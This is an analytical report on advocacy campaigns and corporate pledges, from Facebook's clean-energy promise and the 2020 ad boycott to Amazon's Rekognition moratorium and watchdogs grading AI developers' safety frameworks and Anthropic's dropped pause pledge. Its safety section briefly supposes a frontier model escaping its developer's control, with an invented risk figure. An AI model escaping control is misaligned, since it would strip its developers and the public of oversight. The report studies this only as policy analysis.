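### What happened to the pledges when AI arrived

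A company "matches" its electricity with renewable energy by buying contracts or certificates for as much renewable electricity as it uses over the year. Its data centres still draw whatever power the local grid supplies, which may come from gas or coal. The company can report its emissions by location (what the local grids emitted) or by market (after subtracting what the contracts cover). For 2024, Meta (2025) reported 5,967,348 tonnes of emissions from purchased energy by location and 1,358 tonnes by market.

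Meta has kept its 2018 promise by the second measure, but the first is closer to what the half-million people in Greenpeace's Facebook groups probably thought they were asking for. Matching can still do good if the contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. It does little if the company buys cheap certificates from an existing one, as Greenpeace suspected Netflix of doing in 2017.

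Microsoft's accounts show how much the certificates can lower reported emissions. *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026) explains that Microsoft paused its use of certificates that come from existing projects and are sold separately from the electricity. According to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), its reported emissions from purchased electricity then rose by 945 per cent in a year, while its electricity consumption rose by only 24 per cent. Much of the increase came from emissions that the certificates had previously kept out of the total. The company still says that it matched 100 per cent of its electricity with renewable energy that year, mostly through long-term contracts for new projects.

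AI has made all of this harder, because data centres now use so much more power. The companies' latest annual figures, which Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026) compares, are for 2025:

| Company | Rise in electricity use | Rise in total emissions | Climate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 35% | 45% | "Re-evaluating" net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | 24% | 25% | Keeps its 2030 goal of removing more carbon than it emits |
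| Google | 37% | 18% | Keeps its goal, but calls it harder to reach |
| Amazon | not given | 16% | No review announced |

Most of the new emissions at Meta and Google came from sources not covered by the promises Greenpeace won. Google's operational emissions fell by 2 per cent while its supply-chain emissions rose by 25 per cent, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). At Meta, according to Clubic's *Meta réévalue son objectif zéro émission nette pour 2030*, manufacturing servers and other data-centre equipment accounted for 8.7 million of 11.8 million tonnes. Greenpeace's 2010 demands concerned the electricity that ran the servers, so a company could meet them in full while the factories that made its servers burned more coal every year.

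Meta is now retreating on electricity too. In 2011, as Facebook, it agreed to work with Greenpeace to persuade other companies to develop clean energy instead of reviving coal plants. It has now agreed to support ten gas-fired power plants for Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana. TechRadar's *Meta admits its 2030 net-zero target may not survive the AI boom* reports that Meta left RE100, a group of companies committed to renewable power, in July 2026 because its gas investments conflicted with the membership rules. Investors say in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* that Meta's demand for power has delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska.

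Investors and some senators have taken up the pressure. A 2026 letter held by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee asks Meta why it chose to rely mainly on gas for two new data centres. People who live near data centres often have the more immediate worry that the utility will charge them for new power stations and lines. They also have leverage that Facebook's users never had, because a data centre needs land, water and permits. In January 2026 Microsoft promised that its data centres would not raise residents' electricity prices, and Google says it structures its energy deals to cover the full cost of the power it uses.

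Google presents this as being a good neighbour rather than as a concession, and it is hard to tell how much local protest influenced it. The promise is cheap for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. It protects household bills but does not address emissions, because a company can keep it by paying the full cost of a gas plant.

### The advertising boycott of July 2020

On 17 June 2020, three weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, six groups asked large companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. Common Sense Media's *ADL, NAACP, Sleeping Giants, Common Sense, Free Press, and Color of Change* (2020) lists them in its title. The ADL fights antisemitism, and the NAACP is the oldest large American civil rights organisation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and two Latino groups later joined the coalition, which called itself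 Stop Hate for Profit.

Its ten demands fell into three groups:

- **Accountability:** appoint a senior executive with civil rights expertise, submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refund advertisers whose adverts had run beside content that Facebook later removed.
- **Content:** remove groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, Holocaust denial and similar causes, change the rules that let hate spread, stop recommending hateful groups, automatically flag hateful posts in private groups for human review, and end the exemptions for politicians.
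- **Help for victims:** set up expert teams to review reports of identity-based hate, and let people facing severe harassment speak to a Facebook employee.

Advertisers responded quickly, including Ford, Starbucks, Microsoft and Unilever. KQED counted nearly 1,000 companies by the second week of July, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 1,000 companies pause advertising on Facebook* puts the total above 1,000. A year later Stop Hate for Profit (2021), which organised the campaign, claimed "thousands". Facebook's shares fell by about 8 per cent on 26 June, the day Unilever announced its pause, but recovered within two weeks.

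The boycott had little effect on Facebook's revenue because the company had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses. By an outside estimate, the hundred largest supplied about 6 per cent of its advertising revenue in 2019. Even if all hundred had stopped advertising for July, Facebook would have lost about half a per cent of a year's advertising revenue. Some of the companies that joined may have welcomed a reason to cut their marketing budgets during the pandemic. Facebook's revenue rose by about a fifth in 2020.

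On 7 July Zuckerberg and two other executives met the organisers on Zoom. Rashad Robinson of Color of Change, a racial justice group, said afterwards that the executives had turned up "expecting an 'A' for attendance". Stop Hate for Profit later wrote that Zuckerberg had made clear he did not intend to act on its requests.

Facebook made some concessions. It said it was ready to discuss an audit with advertising industry bodies, though Stop Hate for Profit complained that it had given no details. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, Facebook agreed to create an executive post for civil rights but refused the demands about content. That October, Facebook also banned Holocaust denial, which the ADL had sought for years. The boycott may have hastened this decision, but a presidential election was weeks away and Facebook was tightening many of its rules.

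In a statement published by the NAACP, the organisers called the July boycott "a warning shot" and said that many companies had agreed to join future pauses. No later pause was nearly as large. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, notably about immigration and gender. It also stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations and began waiting for users to report them. The coalition had asked for more automatic flagging, so on this point Meta was further from the demand than when the boycott began.

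### Why Facebook moved on coal and not on hate speech

The two campaigns' immediate gains differed less than their organisers' reactions. Greenpeace got weak versions of some of its five demands and bought an advert thanking Facebook. The coalition got weak versions of two or three of its ten demands and called the meeting a disappointment. The results diverged more later, as Facebook kept strengthening its promise on energy for most of a decade but reversed much of its policy on speech.

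The best explanation for the campaigns' different results is that stricter speech rules would hurt Facebook's business more than giving up coal power. Users can't tell which power station supplies Facebook's electricity, but speech rules change the product they use. Stricter rules mean paying more moderators, wrongly deleting more posts and recommending fewer of the groups that keep people on the site. Facebook's response to the ten demands fits this explanation, because in July 2020 it was willing to discuss a new executive and an audit but not what users could post.

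Meta's retreat on clean power supports the same explanation. While electricity was a modest expense, the company could be selective about its source. Once its AI plans depended on getting huge amounts of power quickly, it turned to gas. In the decision rule given earlier, the cost of complying (C) had risen, and the penalty for breaking its commitment (R) had probably fallen, since Greenpeace's mass campaign had ended 15 years before.

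How easily progress could be measured explains only part of the difference between the two campaigns' results. Greenpeace could check where Facebook built its data centres, while nobody can easily measure how much hate a platform carries. But Facebook also did not accept several of the coalition's demands that were easy to check, such as refunds for advertisers, and its 2011 promise included no date or figure.

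Facebook's millions of advertisers help explain why the boycott hurt so little, but they don't explain why Greenpeace did better either, because Greenpeace didn't take away any advertisers. The coalition weakened its threat further by announcing when the boycott would end. Facebook knew its advertisers would be back in August, so it could work out the most it stood to lose, which was not much. AI developers' revenue, like Facebook's, is spread across many payers, though to differing degrees.

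Greenpeace also had more to offer once Facebook agreed. It could praise the company, promote its data-centre designs and turn its attention to Apple, while the scorecards gave Facebook a reason to keep improving. Researchers have studied this mix of conflict and dialogue in Greenpeace's other campaigns. The coalition said it was willing to keep talking, but it would have struggled to offer a similar deal. Hardly anyone was campaigning for Facebook to burn more coal, whereas many American politicians and users thought that it already removed too many posts. Any concession to the coalition would have started a conflict with them, and public thanks from the coalition would not have made up for that.

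## Facial recognition: Amazon and the festivals that might have used it

In June 2020, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year. Such software compares a photograph of a face with a collection of others and picks out likely matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had spent two years pressing Amazon to stop selling it to police. Another group, Fight for the Future, pressed possible customers, first music festivals and later shops, and collected dozens of statements that they would not use the technology, though many of these organizations seem never to have planned to use it.

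### Amazon's police customers

Amazon launched its facial recognition software, Rekognition, in 2016. In May 2018 the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* described how the company had helped the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida, set it up. The sheriff's deputies had an app that checked any image against 300,000 faces, and Orlando was searching for people in footage from its surveillance cameras. The sheriff's office paid between $6 and $12 a month, according to Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police*.

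The ACLU demanded that Amazon stop supplying face surveillance to governments. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that nearly 70 civil rights groups, over 400 academics and more than 150,000 members of the public had backed the demand by late July. Some shareholders also backed it. Amazon employees did too, weeks after protests by Google's staff had helped end Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage.

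Campaigners also pressed Amazon's customers. The ACLU of Florida wrote to Orlando's mayor and council, and the city said in June that its contract had expired, though Fortune (2018) noted that the city had not ruled out a new one. On 6 July two city officials asked to continue the pilot, according to a records request in MuckRock's *Orlando facial recognition*.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

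That July the ACLU of Northern California ran a $12.33 test of Rekognition, using it to search 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for the face of every sitting member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19, to people who had been arrested.

Rekognition compares two photographs, gives a confidence score that they show the same person, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The ACLU left the threshold at Amazon's default, 80 per cent. Amazon replied that this was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for police work, according to WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects*. It told Courthouse News that the ACLU should have used 95 per cent. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (and misses more true ones), so the ACLU's count would probably have been lower. But this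 was an awkward defence, because Amazon was admitting that its default was unsuitable for police, and a force that didn't change it would have searched as the ACLU did.

People of color made up 39 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the 39 per cent is only 11 people. Also, if people of color were overrepresented in the arrest photographs, members of color had more chances of a false match however good the software was.

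An audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, published in January 2019, gave better evidence. It tested how well Rekognition guessed the sex of people in photographs. The software mistook darker-skinned women for men about 31 per cent of the time and made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. Other AI researchers later verified the findings, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, but Amazon never conceded that the software was biased. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to an arrest photograph, so the audit did not measure how often police would stop the wrong person.

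The ACLU's choice to test the software on members of Congress was effective. Two of the congressmen it misidentified, John Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, on the day the results came out and demanded a meeting.

### Two years of refusal, then a moratorium

None of this produced a pledge. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, argued that the people who use a technology must be responsible for it, and said that Amazon would cut off any police force that misused Rekognition, as quoted in CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. At the 2019 annual meeting, a proposal to stop selling Rekognition to governments won about 2 per cent of the vote, while a milder one for an independent study of the risks won about 28 per cent. Shareholders voted on further proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, according to Business & Human Rights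 Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, but Amazon still did not change its position.

George Floyd was murdered two days before that meeting. On 8 June IBM told Congress it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced its moratorium on 10 June. Microsoft then said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law, an easier commitment to make because it was not already selling to them.

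Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long and mentions neither Floyd nor the campaign. In it, Amazon says it hopes a year will give Congress time to pass rules. Vanian's *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (2020) reports that Fight for the Future called the announcement a "public relations stunt".

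### What moved Amazon

Amazon did not explain why it acted that week (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). The timing suggests that the protests over Floyd's murder were responsible. Amazon had refused requests from its staff, some of its shareholders, 70 civil rights groups and members of Congress for two years, then gave way 16 days after Floyd died. IBM and Microsoft acted in the same week, although the ACLU had directed this campaign at Amazon. A shock to all three companies at once explains that better than the campaign alone.

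But Floyd's murder had nothing to do with software, so it could embarrass Amazon only if people knew that the company sold face matching to police and had some reason to think it worked badly on black people. They knew because of the ACLU's emails, the test on Congress and the audit. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, a digital rights group, said at the time that the decision followed years of pressure, however sudden it appeared. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement to shareholders offers some support for this, as it describes the company consulting civil society groups in early 2020 and then tightening its terms for police. But those terms regulated how police used Rekognition, which suggests that Amazon still meant to keep them as customers.

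Amazon explained the moratorium by pointing to Congress, where Democrats had proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal use of facial recognition. This fits Egorov and Harstad's model, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation. But the threat of regulation can't fully explain the moratorium, because Amazon kept it in place after Congress failed to act.

Amazon most likely conceded when it did because of the protests, and made this particular concession because of the campaign. Without the campaign, Amazon might have responded to Floyd's murder with a donation and a statement, as many companies did.

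The concession probably cost Amazon little, if other police forces paid about $12 a month. In the decision rule given earlier, C was already small, and the threatened damage D rose sharply in June 2020. The low cost makes the two years of refusal harder to explain. Amazon may have been protecting a market it expected to grow. It may also have feared that giving in would invite further demands, for instance over its marketing of Rekognition to immigration authorities.

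### What the moratorium covers in 2026

In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future warned in the Daily Dot that Amazon "could change its mind tomorrow". The moratorium was still in the service terms AWS updated in May 2026.

The moratorium is narrower than Amazon's announcement of 10 June 2020, which referred simply to "police use". It applies to police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* uses archived copies of the terms to show that the restriction to criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June.

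The wording of Amazon's moratorium began to matter in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition to search images for things such as nudity, weapons and explosives. S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York privacy group, accused Amazon of breaking its promise. Amazon replied that the moratorium covered only police departments' use of face comparison, and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. The inventory did not mention face matching, and the FBI would not discuss the matter. Amazon's terms also set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which implies that some agencies are still allowed to use it.

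A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies this. Amazon's promise is much harder for outsiders to check than a cage-free pledge, because usually only Amazon and the police force know which Rekognition features the force is using.

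### Forty festivals with no plans

Fight for the Future started its festival campaign in September 2019, before facial recognition had become common at concerts. Ticketmaster had invested in Blink Identity, a company that wanted to admit ticket-holders by scanning their faces, but had not put the system into use. Ticketmaster's parent, Live Nation, had promoted the partnership to investors. Evan Greer, Fight for the Future's deputy director, argued that campaigners had to act before the technology became "baked in" (Reilly, 2019, *Musicians and Fans Unite to Keep Facial Recognition Tech Out of Concerts*).

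The group published a scorecard of festivals and recruited musicians, including Tom Morello of Rage Against the Machine. Fans sent thousands of emails. The organiser of Coachella at first declined to comment, so on 3 October the group called on sponsors to abandon festivals run by its parent company, AEG Presents. Within hours AEG's chief operating officer emailed to say that its festivals did not use facial recognition and that they "do not have plans to implement" it.

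Three weeks later, Fight for the Future's *'Facial recognition at festivals is dead'* (2019) declared victory, with statements on record from more than 40 festivals. The group estimated it had done "tens of millions of dollars of economic damage" to the technology's makers, but gave no calculation. Vice's *40 major music festivals have pledged not to use facial recognition technology* described the festivals' statements as promises.

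A representative of Bonnaroo and Austin City Limits told the music site Stereogum that the two festivals had made no pledge, did not use facial recognition and did not "currently have any plans" to (*Bonnaroo, Austin City Limits, Electric Forest Among Festivals Not Using Facial Recognition*). The victory announcement did not name any festival that had cancelled a planned system. Its best evidence of a change of course was Live Nation's investment, but Ticketmaster's statement left room for "opt-in" use later. Greer herself asked why Ticketmaster would not "explicitly commit".

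A company gives up almost nothing by promising not to use a technology it had no plans to use. In the decision rule, C is close to zero, so even a weak threat will get the company to sign. The company then keeps its word until it wants the technology, at which point C rises. If it said only that it had no current plans, it can change them without breaking a promise, so the penalty R is also small.

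Such statements can still be useful. They may deter investors in the technology, and a festival that has made one publicly may hesitate to go back on it, but counting the statements does not measure these effects. It is unclear how many of the 40 festivals have since adopted facial recognition.

Madison Square Garden in New York was a harder target because it was reportedly already scanning faces in 2019. In 2023 more than 100 musicians, including Morello, said they would boycott venues that used facial recognition, and several small independent venues promised not to use it. Madison Square Garden's owner did not give up the technology, which it has used to keep out lawyers from firms involved in lawsuits against the company.

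### Shops that changed their minds

Retailers are a better test of how much these statements mean, because some of them later wanted the technology. Fight for the Future's *New Report and Scorecard Shows Which Retailers Are Using Facial Recognition* (2021) listed Walmart and Kroger as users that May. By July, after thousands of tweets and emails, Fight for the Future (2021) announced that both had committed not to use it. Home Depot, Target, Costco, CVS, Dollar Tree and Verizon confirmed that they did not use it and had no plans to. RetailWire's *Can facial recognition outlast its bad press?* (2021) described all eight as having made commitments.

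*Wegmans is scanning your face at some stores* (Meyersohn, 2026) reported that by January 2026 Walmart, Kroger and Home Depot relied on facial recognition, according to their privacy policies. These are three of the eight companies, including both whose commitments looked most like concessions. Privacy policies can cover more than what happens in stores, but Home Depot explicitly lists facial recognition among the information it collects. *Home Depot Sued for Secretly Using Facial Recognition Technology on Self-Checkout Cameras* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which a customer alleges that the company scanned his face at a self-checkout without telling him.

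Even Walmart may have had nothing to give up when it made its commitment in 2021, because it had tested facial recognition and dropped it by 2015, according to Fortune (2015). The scorecard was also not always reliable about which companies used the technology. Apple and Lowe's told Business Insider that the campaign had wrongly listed them as users, while Macy's confirmed that it scanned faces in a few stores.

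Shoppers often learn about the scanning only where a law requires shops to disclose it. New York City has such a law, and in January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans put up signs there saying that it might collect data on customers' faces, eyes and voices. The signs caused an uproar. Erie County has since banned private companies from collecting biometric data, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026).

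## Watchdogs that ask AI developers for written safety policies

Since 2024, a few small non-profits have asked AI developers for written plans to control dangerous models, and have graded those plans. Governments, rather than these groups, obtained the main promises in this field, which are the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. The non-profits mostly check whether companies have kept those promises.

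### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for instance, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) notes that the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

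The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds, and they may change their approach as long as they publish their reasons.

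Some companies were already writing such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, dates the first ones to September 2023. A typical policy lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them and matches each one to a safeguard. Google DeepMind, for example, uses a scale of security levels and recommends at least level 2 for a model that could help people make biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research.

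Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety policy, but it is harder to check whether the company follows it, because the testing is done in private.

### The campaign against Cognition

Tyler Johnston came to AI from farm-animal advocacy and founded The Midas Project in early 2024. When it launched its first campaign that June, he wrote on the EA Forum that cage-free campaigners had created a "race to the top" among food companies, and that he wanted to start one among AI companies. He thought regulation was the most promising solution but was coming too slowly. Other activists tended to dismiss voluntary policies as a whitewash or to demand a worldwide halt to AI development. Johnston, who sat on the board of one group that wanted a pause, thought there was also room for a group that pressed the least responsible companies to catch up with the rest.

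He started with Cognition, a company less than a year old that investors valued at $2 billion. It makes Devin, a coding agent that can browse the web and write and run code on its own. The Midas Project could not find a safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not answer the group's emails. The group then publicly demanded an "industry-standard" policy for evaluating risks. It asked supporters to sign a petition, post on Twitter, and email or phone particular people. These tactics were much milder than those the Open Wing Alliance had threatened to use against Carrefour.

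Readers of the EA Forum doubted the choice of target. One asked why the group had not gone after a company that trains large models, since Cognition builds on other companies' models. *Devin*, the AI Agent Index's entry on Cognition's product, lists OpenAI's o1 among those models, so Cognition is an AI customer as well as a maker of AI products. Johnston agreed that the big developers mattered more. He had chosen Cognition because its product was risky, it was far behind on safety and it was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". He said animal groups had also started small, getting local restaurants to drop foie gras years before they took on McDonald's. Another argument for the choice, which he did not make, is that Cognition needs to test some of the risk itself, because OpenAI can test o1 but does not decide what Devin may do with it.

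Another reader doubted that shaming would work on a company that sells to businesses, and thought AI companies worry less about their public image than about regulation and losing staff. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with caterers that supply hospitals and universities, because each of those customers is worth so much. He also pointed to 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors in the Chicken Watch database. The reader conceded, perhaps too quickly. As Johnston said, a university cares how its caterer treats hens partly because its students do, and some of those manufacturers sell to the public under their own brands. It is not obvious who would put similar pressure on a software team that buys Devin.

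A third reader complained that the website did not list who ran the group, so it might be one of Cognition's competitors. Johnston wanted to protect contributors' privacy, and said the group's leadership and funding would appear in its public filings.

The campaign seems to have failed. The AI Agent Index lists Devin's safety policies as "Unknown". Cognition has since published *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), a page for people who find flaws in its software, and an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) for its customers. Neither is the risk evaluation policy that The Midas Project asked for.

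Johnston had said that the group planned to keep up the pressure until it won. But The Midas Project does not list Cognition among its initiatives on a later version of its home page. The list includes a tracker of the Seoul promises, an open letter to OpenAI with more than 10,000 signatures and the OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about that company. The group does not claim on the page that any of its campaigns has won a written safety policy. Campaign groups usually publicize their victories, so there may not have been one, though a home page is weak evidence.

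The group also had far fewer resources than the cage-free campaigners. Most of its participants are volunteers, and Johnston warned at the launch that some foundations would find attacks on AI companies too risky to fund.

### Grading the promises

After the Seoul frameworks came due on 10 February 2025, the Midas Project graded all 16 signatories on five components of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better policies had vague thresholds, so it is hard for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one.

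Whether a company has a policy is a matter of fact, unlike the grades, which are one campaign group's opinion. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve companies that had published a safety policy. The list did not include six of the original 16 signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai.

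Wang and colleagues used a more careful method to assess the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

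OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 and Apple 13, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its word, though it may have done so. This matters most for model weights, since a company that fully described its defences would help thieves. Some high scores don't mean much either. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents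 the detection of child abuse.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the highest-scoring companies may have promised what they were already doing, as the music festivals did with facial recognition.

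The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, publishes the broadest scorecard. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

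| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

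The overall grade reflects written policies as well as military contracts, safety test results and lawsuits over users' suicides. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and admits it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

The Index is not neutral. A company's grade depends partly on whether it filled in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts are seriously worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That might excuse some of Mistral's low marks, but it does not explain why the company still had no framework 16 months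 after the Seoul deadline.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

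The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, the company may now consider how its risks compare with those of its competitors. If this comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. As the watchdogs wanted, the policy also adds a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures.

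The argument for the change is that one company's pause does not reduce the danger from rivals that continue. Anthropic still supports a pause in principle. In 2026, the company and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or stop, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

The Index's experts were not persuaded and complained of a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If companies may relax their safeguards whenever their competitors do, each can cite the others as justification, and the Future of Life Institute warns of a collective race to the bottom.

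Anthropic's argument works better for some dangers than for others. If several companies already sell models that could help someone make a weapon, one more such model may add little risk. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate chance of disaster. If five companies each ran an independent 2 per cent risk of losing control (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be 9.6 per cent. If one company paused, that chance would fall to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of nearly a fifth. A defender of Anthropic could reply that a company at the frontier also makes its rivals safer, through its research or its influence on governments, and would lose some of that influence by pausing, though nobody knows how large that effect is.

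It is also unfair to blame Anthropic alone, because it was following its competitors at least as much as leading them. A year earlier, Google had warned that it might not adopt some protections unless other developers did the same. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' models, provided it does so publicly, keeps the overall risk of severe harm from rising and stays more protective than those companies.

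All four companies had signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for what competitors do, so the new policies are hard to square with it. But since the signatories choose their own thresholds and may revise their approach, it would be difficult to prove that any of them has broken it. (Campaigners have accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in a different way, over a late safety report.)

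The decision rule helps explain the timing, because the cost of complying (C) was small while no model was near a threshold and rose once pausing meant giving up sales. Without the pledge, Anthropic may still pause, but if it carries on, nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise.

### Have low grades changed anything?

Anthropic's standing in the Index did not fall after it dropped its pledge. It got a C+ in both the winter of 2025 and July 2026, and ranked first both times. The experts criticised the retreat and asked the company to reverse it, but still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework. This outcome is likely when the overall grade averages six areas, because a company can make up for a broken promise with good marks elsewhere. The grade added almost nothing to the penalty for breaking a promise (R in the decision rule).

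The best sign that watchdogs influence developers concerns whistleblowing policies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and called such changes a relatively easy way to improve a score. A year later, Anthropic had published one. The timing is consistent with the Index having had an effect, but Anthropic may have been copying OpenAI or acting for its own reasons. Publishing the policy was also a smaller concession than promising to stop training a model.

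Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now fill it in, while hardly any were interested at first. He has an interest in believing this, and a company can answer questions about safety without improving it. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the survey.

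The lowest-ranked companies have mostly not improved. Mistral and Z.ai have still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. xAI, which The Midas Project had marked down in February 2025, had a framework by that August. But the Index's experts found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, so a model could cross a threshold without triggering any response. Several weaknesses have persisted through more than one round of grading. For example, companies still rarely set numerical thresholds, although reviewers complained about this in earlier editions.

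Some safety policies have become more detailed, perhaps more because of the law than because of the watchdogs' grades. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws add a legal penalty for companies that ignore their own policies, which the watchdogs could not impose themselves. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

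## Google DeepMind and the late safety report

In March 2025 Google released its most advanced model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report, although it had signed the Seoul commitments the year before. That year the activist group PauseAI tried to make Google keep those commitments. PauseAI ultimately wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, but in this campaign it mainly asked Google to publish its test results promptly and say who else had tested the model.

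### From the release to the open letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and within days offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Developers usually publish a model card with a new model, describing what it can do and how they tested it, but Google did not. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The spokesperson did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental".

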